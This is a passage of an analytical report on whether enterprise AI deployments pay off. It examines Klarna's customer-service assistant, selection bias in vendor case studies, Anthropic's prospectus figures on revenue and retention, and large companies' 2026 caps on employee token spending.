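Klarna's spending on customer service and operations still rose, from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later. This doesn't contradict the claimed saving, because the number of active users grew by 32% and spending per active user fell by about 10%. If spending had grown as fast as the number of users, it would have been about $55 million, roughly $5 million more than Klarna spent that quarter.

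That comparison could miss most of the assistant's effect, since Klarna was already using it in both quarters. It could also overstate the effect, because newer users may ask fewer questions. Customer service and operations probably also includes work that the assistant doesn't do.

Klarna's accounts for the whole company are even harder to connect to the assistant. In February, Klarna (2026) reported that since late 2022 its revenue had grown by 104%, while its operating expenses had fallen by 8% and its headcount by 49%. It credited "AI-enabled productivity", but the comparison starts more than a year before the assistant launched. Wayt (2024) saw some evidence of savings from AI in the accounts for the first nine months of 2024. Those accounts also showed a 16% fall in sales and marketing costs, which a customer service assistant wouldn't explain.

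Klarna's adjusted operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was $91 million, more than three times what it was a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Its transaction margin, which is revenue minus the direct costs of its payments and loans, rose by about $132 million, but its operating profit rose by only about $62 million, so its other costs seem to have grown by about $70 million. The increase in profit came from payments and lending, not from lower spending on staff.

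Klarna now combines the assistant with human agents. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that Klarna planned to have human agents serve its premium customers while AI answered easy questions. It planned to recruit some of those agents from its own customers, who would log in when needed. *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, 2026) also describes a mixture of AI and human agents in June 2026, and puts the assistant's workload at about 1.3 million enquiries a month. This is down from 2.3 million conversations in the first month, although the number of human agents the assistant is claimed to equal has risen. Klarna may have changed how it counts conversations, or the assistant may now handle longer ones.

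Even so, the assistant probably saves Klarna more than it costs to run. If each conversation cost 6 cents, as in the earlier example of a shopping chatbot on Fable 5.2, 2.3 million conversations a month would cost about $1.7 million a year, or about 4% of the $40 million Klarna expected to gain. Even a tenth of that gain would be more than twice the token bill, though Klarna also has to pay for engineers and maintenance.

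Klarna has used its AI assistant for more than two years and kept it through a change of strategy, which is better evidence of lasting value than the first-month results. But the project, which looked finished in 2024, turned out to need more people, so any savings forecast that left out their cost was too high.

### Why published cases look so successful

Vendors choose which projects to publish. Anthropic's *Build with Claude*, an index of case studies, features successes such as StackBlitz, a web development platform that reached $4 million in annual recurring revenue in four weeks. If a vendor finishes 100 projects and publishes its ten best, readers see ten successes whether 20 or 90 of the projects succeeded. The published results can also be exaggerated even if every figure is accurate. If none of the 100 projects had any effect, but chance typically moved each client's output up or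 down by 20%, the ten best would still show an average gain of about 35%.

The choice of measure adds to the problem. CRN relays Ode's statement that a project with Casper Studios reduced bottlenecks from slow tasks by 70% at Sphera, another software company. Bottlenecks have no standard unit, so the figure could mean fewer delays or shorter ones. A project with no effect, measured in five unrelated ways, has a 97% chance of showing improvement on at least one.

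Clients have little reason to publicize a failed system, since the manager who approved it gains nothing by doing so and the company may still need the vendor's help. The MIT NANDA report, for example, didn't name the law firm with the $50,000 contract tool. Klarna's problems became public partly because it had advertised its success so widely. Once problems are public, press coverage can exaggerate them. Leggett called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" while the assistant was still handling most of the company's enquiries.

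Ode's record is harder to interpret because its investors own about half of its clients, including at least six Blackstone companies. The State of AI calls this a "closed loop", in which investors supply the customers whose revenue then makes the investment look sound. Winning a contract against Accenture would be stronger evidence that Ode is good at its work. The other half of Ode's clients have no such connection, so whether they renew in 2027 will be more informative.

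A client choosing a vendor can avoid much of this bias by asking for a list of every project the vendor started in one quarter at least a year ago, calling clients picked at random from it, and asking each whether the system still runs, what it costs now and who maintains it. If only half of 20 listed projects were still running, the chance that five picked at random all were would be less than 2%. Vendors may refuse to share the list for confidentiality reasons. The client could then ask how many projects were started and how many are still running, and require the vendor to guarantee those figures in the contract.

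## What vendors' accounts reveal about usage revenue

A vendor's accounts show how much customers spend on model usage and whether they keep spending, but not whether any one client gained. Anthropic's are the most detailed, because it has to publish them before it can sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and added third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Spending on Anthropic's models has grown very fast. This growth is fairly good evidence that customers find the models useful and weaker evidence that they profit from them, but it provides almost no evidence about deployment projects.

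### How much customers spend

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). About 80% of the first-half total, or $13.1 billion, came from business customers on usage-based pricing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Unaudited accounts show another $17.0 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

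The quarterly figures below come from Rijo and from Sacra's *Anthropic*, or follow from their totals.

| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Contracted future revenue at the end | Not given | $10.8bn | $13.8bn |

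Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that more than 11,900 Anthropic customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September, up from 950 a year earlier. These customers provided 74% of revenue and spent $2.2 million each on average, though only about 1,900 of them spent more than $1 million.

A few very large accounts raise the average. The five biggest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Anthropic depended even more on its largest accounts in 2025, when two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue, according to McEachran's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

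Spending also varies with the type of work. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that staff who use Anthropic's business product for anything other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. At the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output, the average developer used $856 of tokens in April. Coding therefore probably accounts for much of Anthropic's growth. Neither figure would include spending on a custom system that processes insurance claims through the API.

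### What 900% retention means

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of approximately 900%. Net revenue retention is what a fixed group of customers spends now, divided by what the same group spent a year earlier. The group includes customers who have since left, but not new ones. At 900%, a group that spent $1 million last year spends $9 million this year. In June, before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's retention at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%.

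Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from customers Anthropic already had. Its revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If those customers spent nine times as much a year later, they provided about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion in revenue, or 73%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may calculate retention over a different period or for only some customers.

Clients' total spending can grow ninefold even if most of them leave. Suppose ten clients spend $100,000 each, and a year later nine have left and the tenth spends $9 million. Retention is still 900%. Anthropic's growth was clearly more widespread than this, because the number of customers spending at least $100,000 rose more than twelvefold. But a single ratio for the whole company doesn't show how many customers tried the models and stopped, or how many kept spending steadily. Before the filing, the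 analyst Harrison Rolfes said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that investors needed to know how many people were "consistently paying the same amount".

### Whether repeat spending shows value

The best argument that clients benefit is that they keep paying when they could stop. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with limited or no notice. Rivals sell comparable models. The customers counted in the retention figure have had about a year to learn what the models can do for them. A client that increases its spending ninefold under these conditions presumably expects to gain.

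Customers do switch vendors when they are unhappy. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a *Forbes* report that Sacra cites. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to stronger competition from OpenAI and others, and mentions claims that demand dips at that time of year. If customers can switch this easily, lock-in doesn't explain most of the repeat spending. But a client that picks Anthropic over OpenAI has only compared two models, and may never have checked whether the work was worth automating.

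A client can also increase its spending ninefold before it knows whether it has benefited. If a company spends $20,000 on a pilot in 2025 and $180,000 on a rollout in 2026, the vendor's revenue retention rate for that client is 900% in 2026, even if the client measures the results in 2027 and cancels.

Token spending can also grow because managers order it. The software company told its engineers to double their output before anyone could know the results, so its token spending would probably have risen just as fast even if it had gained nothing.

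Some of the largest customers may be software companies that build Claude into products they sell, rather than businesses that use it in their own operations. A customer that spends $1.7 billion in nine months could be such a software company. Its spending would then depend on whether its own customers benefit. If it charges them less than the tokens cost in order to grow, its investors may be paying for part of the rise in usage.

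Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in those nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers breaking its rules, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. That usage doesn't improve an ordinary client's business. Some outside experts think much of it was distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of queries and trains another model on the answers.

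Many big companies may not have looked closely at what they spend on AI. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but those payments made up less than 0.1% of the companies' expenses in the third quarter. At a company with expenses of $20 billion a year, that is under $20 million. A saving or loss of that size would be hard to find in the accounts. Scrutiny is increasing, though, as several large buyers capped their AI spending in 2026.

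Even so, trials, orders from managers and resale seem unlikely to explain all the spending of 11,900 large customers, most of whom can leave at short notice. Many of them probably get something worth more than their monthly bill. But a client with a custom system may still not have recovered what it paid to build it.

### Contracts and price cuts

Customers have committed to little future business with Anthropic relative to its current sales. Its contracted future revenue, meaning sales agreed but not yet delivered, was $13.8 billion at the end of September, about four-fifths of one quarter's sales. The full amount may be higher, because US accounting rules let companies leave out contracts of a year or less. The reported total grew by 28% during the third quarter, more slowly than revenue.

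Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers to non-cancellable multi-year contracts that set a minimum spend in exchange for cheaper tokens. These contracts suit a client whose usage is steady, but the minimum can keep a client from saving money when a better model lowers the cost of its work. Anthropic says, for example, that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

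Repeat spending will become weaker evidence of value as more customers commit to a minimum spend in return for discounts. Suppose a client uses $1.25 million of tokens a year at list prices and promises to spend at least $1 million a year in return for a 20% discount. A new model then does the same work for 40% less. Without the contract, the client's bill would fall to $0.75 million. Under the contract, the client needs only $0.6 million of usage but still pays $1 million. Staff may then find uses for the other $0.4 million that they would never have paid for separately.

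Competition has so far lowered prices, but revenue has kept growing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. At the old prices, third-quarter usage would have brought in about $17.6 billion, so customers paid about 3% less for that usage. Usage grew by about 52% in three months, and the lower prices may have caused some of that growth.

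The $600 million is a real saving for clients, but it is much smaller than the extra $5.4 billion they spent. If a vendor makes each task 40% cheaper, its customers must run 67% more tasks to keep its revenue the same. Anthropic can therefore cut prices and still have a strong interest in finding more work for its models.

### What it costs to serve customers

How much a vendor gains from extra usage depends on its margin, and reports of Anthropic's margin are hard to reconcile. Kahn's article puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half, which implies a margin of 85%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* uses the same percentage. But Kahn's figure for research computing alone is larger than Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure expense for those six months, about $8.9 billion on Sacra's figures.

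That total sets a lower limit on the margin from usage. Even if all of Anthropic's computing had gone to serving customers and none to developing new models, 45% of revenue would have remained in the first half and 42% in the third quarter. Sacra warns that this isn't a gross margin, because the expense includes other work. The margin on usage is probably well above 45% before fees to cloud companies and other selling costs. Activant's assumption of 50% to 70% therefore looks plausible, which supports its argument that a vendor could recover its engineers' pay from a large client's usage.

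Cloud companies also have a financial interest in this usage. McEachran reports that about 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September came through them. Fried points out that they collect a platform fee from these sales and also charge Anthropic for computing. AWS can therefore earn money both ways when its engineers build a client's system on Claude.

### Fixed computing costs

Anthropic's future costs are far more certain than its future revenue. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year.

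Tully calculates that about 70% of the $630 billion in deals listed in Anthropic's October prospectus are non-cancellable. Some are more flexible, such as the agreement with SpaceX, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it doesn't depend on growth to pay next year's bills, but it does after that. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

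Fixed commitments also change how much a vendor earns from unnecessary tokens. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than computing under its long-term contracts. While capacity is that scarce, unnecessary tokens are expensive to serve. If Anthropic later has idle computers that it must pay for anyway, extra tokens will cost it very little, and nearly all of their price will be profit. Usage-based pricing would then create the strongest incentive to use more tokens than the work needs.

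Anthropic could fill the computers without acting on that incentive, by winning new clients or by cutting prices until more work became worth automating. Clients would gain from both. It has already become much more efficient as it has grown. Parekh calculates that it spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought the expensive short-term capacity.

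### OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI hasn't published a comparable prospectus, so its figures come from press reports. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to *Fortune*'s article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing".

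Annualised revenue is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026), so $50 billion means a little over $4 billion a month. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

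Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion at the end of October, but Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full price of sales made through cloud partners. A $70 billion figure for OpenAI circulated in September, and Axios later reported that it had been raised to count partner sales the same way. Much of the apparent gap between the companies therefore comes from accounting. Anthropic's growth would still be exceptional if it counted only its own share of partner sales, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

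OpenAI's two months of flat revenue suggest that vendors can't raise usage revenue whenever they like, since OpenAI controls a deployment company and has a strong incentive to increase revenue. They don't show that its business clients have stopped finding its models useful. Business usage may have grown while revenue stayed flat, because OpenAI also sells subscriptions to consumers and has cut some of its prices for businesses.

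### The missing link to deployment projects

Neither company seems to have published an account that connects deployment projects to the usage they generate. The available figures divide Anthropic's revenue by pricing method, customer size and sales channel, but not by whether a vendor's engineers or the customers themselves built the systems.

Ode's projects can't explain much of Anthropic's growth so far. If Ode had 60 clients and each used $5 million of tokens a year, as in Activant's hypothetical example, they would bring in $300 million, less than half a per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Ode was also founded in May, after much of the growth had already happened.

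Consultancies could account for much more usage revenue. Anthropic has committed an initial $100 million to training and supporting partners that sell and install its models, and PwC includes Claude in its work for clients. Sacra cites one PwC project that cut an underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days, but doesn't report the token bill or the effect on profit.

Anthropic or OpenAI could provide much better evidence by following the clients whose systems their engineers built in a given year. They could publish how many of those systems still run two years later, what each client spends on tokens, and how much finished work each client gets. If token spending doubled while finished work stayed the same, the projects would mainly be selling usage. If both doubled, the client might be gaining as much as the vendor.

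## Why large buyers capped AI spending in 2026

While Anthropic's revenue was multiplying, several of the largest buyers of AI began to limit how much their staff could spend on it. Many technology companies had encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, and some then struggled to show that the extra usage was worth the cost. Uber, which has published the most about its response, reduced the cost of each request and kept expanding its use of AI.

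### Rewards for using more tokens

This push for heavy usage, known as tokenmaxxing, spread through technology companies in early 2026. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which listed the 250 heaviest users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The employee took the leaderboard down in April, two days after the press found out.

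Token counts like these make the cost look higher than it probably was. At $5 per million tokens, the Claude Opus 4.6 price that Munis uses, Meta's 60 trillion tokens would have cost $300 million. But most of what a coding agent reads is cached text, which is much cheaper. In late October, businesses that tracked their token spending with Ramp, a financial software company, paid OpenAI and Anthropic an average of $0.56 per million tokens. At that rate, Meta's tokens would have cost about $34 million.

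Amazon employees created a similar ranking, Kirorank, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. It scored staff on their activity in Kiro, Amazon's coding platform, and some employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to move up the ranking. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had told staff the scores wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway. One employee told 404 Media they had cheated after managers complained about how little the employee used AI.

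Executives at the chip maker Nvidia and at OpenAI, which both earn more when businesses use more AI, publicly encouraged heavy use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 didn't use at least $250,000 of tokens a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in May that he was excited to see what tokenmaxxing start-ups would do.

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had a better argument. He said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive, so there should be "no limit". If he was right, the engineer cost twice as much but each piece of work cost 60% to 80% less. But one manager's estimate for one exceptional engineer is not evidence that other employees would gain by spending as much.

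Rewarding usage for a short time may also be reasonable. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive, although he thought Amazon's version sounded unhealthy. A company could accept a few months of wasted tokens to get staff to try the tools. After that, it would need to reward finished work instead.

### Uber's budget and its cap

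Uber encouraged staff to use AI coding tools, particularly Claude Code, and ranked teams on a leaderboard by total usage. Angelo (2026) reports in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* that the company spent its whole 2026 budget for those tools in that time. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, finds this unsurprising because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone knew how popular coding agents would become. The overrun shows that Uber made a poor forecast, but it doesn't by itself show that the company wasted the money.

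Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, gave a better reason for concern in May when he said it was very hard to connect the usage statistics to, for example, 25% more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, though he acknowledged that Uber might be shipping more. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the tools were creating "employees with superpowers". Neither gave a measured effect on Uber's products or profit.

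In June, an Uber spokesperson confirmed a limit of $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An employee who used both Claude Code and Cursor could therefore spend $3,000 a month, though many reports described the limit as $1,500 per employee in total. The limit didn't apply to other kinds of AI software.

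Uber's limit was fairly generous. Stanford's *AI Spend Index*, which uses self-reported figures from 352 companies, gives a median spend of $356 a month per developer. The mean is $2,570 because a few companies spend far more than the rest. Uber's cap therefore probably affected its heaviest users most. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, as in the earlier example, $1,500 of tokens pays for itself once it raises the developer's useful output by 10%. Uber couldn't tell whether it was getting a gain that large.

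Uber may have since changed its cap. In August, *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) described a single allowance shared across all the tools engineers use interactively. Engineers get alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending, and a manager can approve more. Medisetty, an Uber engineer, says the company chose this system to avoid strict caps.

### Limits at other companies

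By mid-June, AT&T had restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, Meta was reportedly reining in staff spending on AI tools, including Anthropic's, and Walmart had also set caps, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had closed its internal AI leaderboard. *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* (The Decoder) reports that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" and said the ranking had created extra costs. In its official announcement, Amazon said instead that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use the tools.

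Some buyers had other reasons to cut back. Microsoft reportedly cancelled most of its direct Claude Code licences in May and moved engineers to GitHub Copilot, which it owns. The move reduces what Microsoft pays a rival, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude Code was worth the money.

Later limits were not necessarily strict either. In October, Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026). An engineer who used the full $200 on 21 working days would still spend $4,200 a month.

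The most widely repeated story of overspending is also the least reliable. An AI consultant told the news site Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* doesn't name the client, and nobody seems to have confirmed the story. Anthropic's five largest customers spent an average of roughly $190 million a month each in the first nine months of 2026. Half a billion is more than two and a half times that, so accidentally spending that much in a month seems unlikely for anyone but one of Anthropic's very largest customers.

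### What the heaviest spenders pay

Ramp has broader data on spending because businesses use its cards and pay bills through its software. In June, its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reported that the top 1% of firms spent $7,449 per employee per month on AI, the top 10% spent $611, and the median firm spent $11.38. The figures cover more than 70,000 American businesses that use Ramp, and these may differ from other businesses. Ramp also sells software for controlling this kind of spending.

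The $7,449 figure may include AI usage by a firm's customers as well as its employees, because Ramp counts payments for tokens and APIs along with subscriptions and coding agents. A five-person start-up whose product runs on Claude could rank among the heaviest spenders because its customers use the product a lot. The median firm pays roughly the price of one cheap subscription per employee, or less, so the alarm over AI bills concerns a small share of businesses.

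Spending kept rising after the caps. According to Ramp, the top 1% of firms that pay for AI spent $9,568 per employee in September, up 12% from August. The median rose 7%, to $15.70. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the June ones, which may include firms that paid nothing. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after many of these companies had set limits.

Caps at a few well-known companies therefore didn't reduce overall demand. They may even have helped some companies spend more, since a finance chief can more easily approve a wider rollout when no single employee can run up an enormous bill.

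### Criticism from Palantir and Microsoft

In July, two technology executives criticized what businesses give up to use AI models. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said American companies were privately "livid" about paying so much for tokens that created no value, and afraid that AI developers would get their intellectual property. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that customers pay twice, once for tokens and again by giving the models their proprietary data. O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, notes that Nadella was promoting Microsoft's own approach at the time.

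Both men's companies compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Palantir offers a software platform and forward deployed engineers, so it competes directly with the two labs' deployment businesses. Microsoft has its own models and deployment unit. It also sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it would still earn money from a customer who took Nadella's advice and kept using as many tokens as before.

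Their criticism could still be right, but Macdonald's is more persuasive because Uber doesn't sell AI models to businesses and he was questioning his own company's purchase. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told O'Brien that many large clients were examining their returns more closely because their token costs had been doubling almost every other month. She said many users chose Anthropic's expensive Opus models for everything, including emails. Bain, which owns a share of OpenAI's deployment business, could profit from clients' worries about costs as well as from their usage.

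### How buyers made AI cheaper

By late 2026, the companies that had capped AI spending and published details were paying less for each piece of AI work. At Uber, weekly users grew sevenfold between February and August, and weekly requests by agents grew 9.4-fold. Total spending had been roughly stable since April, according to Medisetty, though it was higher in August than in February.

Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said restricting access was not why the company's AI spending levelled off (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). The cap probably helped, since Uber introduced it around the same time. But the cost of 1,000 requests also fell by almost 34% from its peak, measured on the same AI model to exclude savings from switching to a cheaper one. This would let Uber run about 52% more requests for the same money.

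Much of the saving came from removing unnecessary tokens. With more than 100 software tools connected, an agent began each session by reading 50,000 to 70,000 tokens of tool descriptions, most of which it would never need, and sent them to the model again on every turn. Over 40 turns, 60,000 tokens add up to 2.4 million, which would cost about $19 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price without caching, though much less with it. Uber's agent now looks up a tool only when it needs one.

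Uber also changed how long the vendor stores text in the cache. At the prices Medisetty gives, storing it for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price. Reading it back costs a tenth. If an engineer takes one ten-minute break, the five-minute cache expires and the vendor has to store the text again:

- five-minute cache: 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5 times the input price
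- one-hour cache: 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 times the input price

The longer cache costs less than the five-minute cache once an engineer takes a single break, as Uber's engineers often do. Uber's automated sub-agents still use the five-minute cache because they finish quickly and don't pause.

The company also moved simple work to cheaper models. It tested models for its code-reviewing agent on real code changes with known bugs, and found one that reviewed more accurately at a much lower cost. Blake reports that AT&T also sent requests to cheaper models, which cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56%, and that it wants open-source models to handle 60% to 70% of its work, up from 40%.

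Businesses can pay less per token without leaving the big vendors. Among those that use Ramp's token tracker, usage rose 37% in the month to late October while spending rose only 9%, so the average price per token fell by about a fifth. OpenAI and Anthropic still supplied 97% of those tokens. The average price could have fallen because customers chose smaller models, cached more text or benefited from price cuts.

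### Whether output fell

Uber's code output doesn't seem to have fallen. In August, Uber attributed more than 70% of its pull requests to agents. ZenML's *Building a Managed Software Factory with Agentic AI*, a summary of a talk by Uber, reports that lines of code per engineer doubled in a year. Medisetty says quality stayed the same or improved.

None of this answers Macdonald's question, because customers don't pay for lines of code, and the GitHub data described earlier showed that extra code can add little to finished releases. Uber now tracks the cost of each merged pull request and completed review, and how often engineers reverse a change. These are much better measures than tokens per employee, but they don't measure revenue or useful features. AT&T, Meta and Apple don't seem to have published comparable figures on output.

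A company could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams different spending limits and comparing their finished work. If teams with half the allowance deliver as much as teams with the full amount, the extra spending did not increase output. The comparison would measure the value of the last tokens a team uses, which matters most for setting a budget.

### Employee tools and custom systems

Some Amazon employees deliberately used tokens on worthless tasks, a practice called tokenmaxxing, which is strong evidence that usage can rise without any matching gain for the client. But the companies that capped spending were mostly limiting coding tools that employees could use as much as they liked. In a custom system that processes insurance claims, the number of claims largely determines how often the model runs, and no employee can climb a leaderboard by running it more. The client can also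 count the claims it settles, which is easier than deciding whether a programmer has produced 25% more useful features.

Waste in a custom system is more likely to come from its design. Unneeded tool descriptions or an overly expensive model would add to the cost of every claim, and the client's staff might never notice. A monthly cap is also a poor remedy, because the system would stop processing claims when it reached the limit. A target for the cost of each settled claim would control spending without interrupting the work.

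Uber could find its own waste because it had engineers who understood the system, test cases drawn from its real work and software that let it change models. Many clients of deployment projects lack those things and depend on the vendor's engineers to find savings, but usage-based pricing discourages the vendor from looking for them. A company can also buy from three AI vendors and still have a claims system that works well with only one of their models. Ramp's finding that the heaviest spenders use several vendors therefore doesn't establish its conclusion that they aren't locked in.
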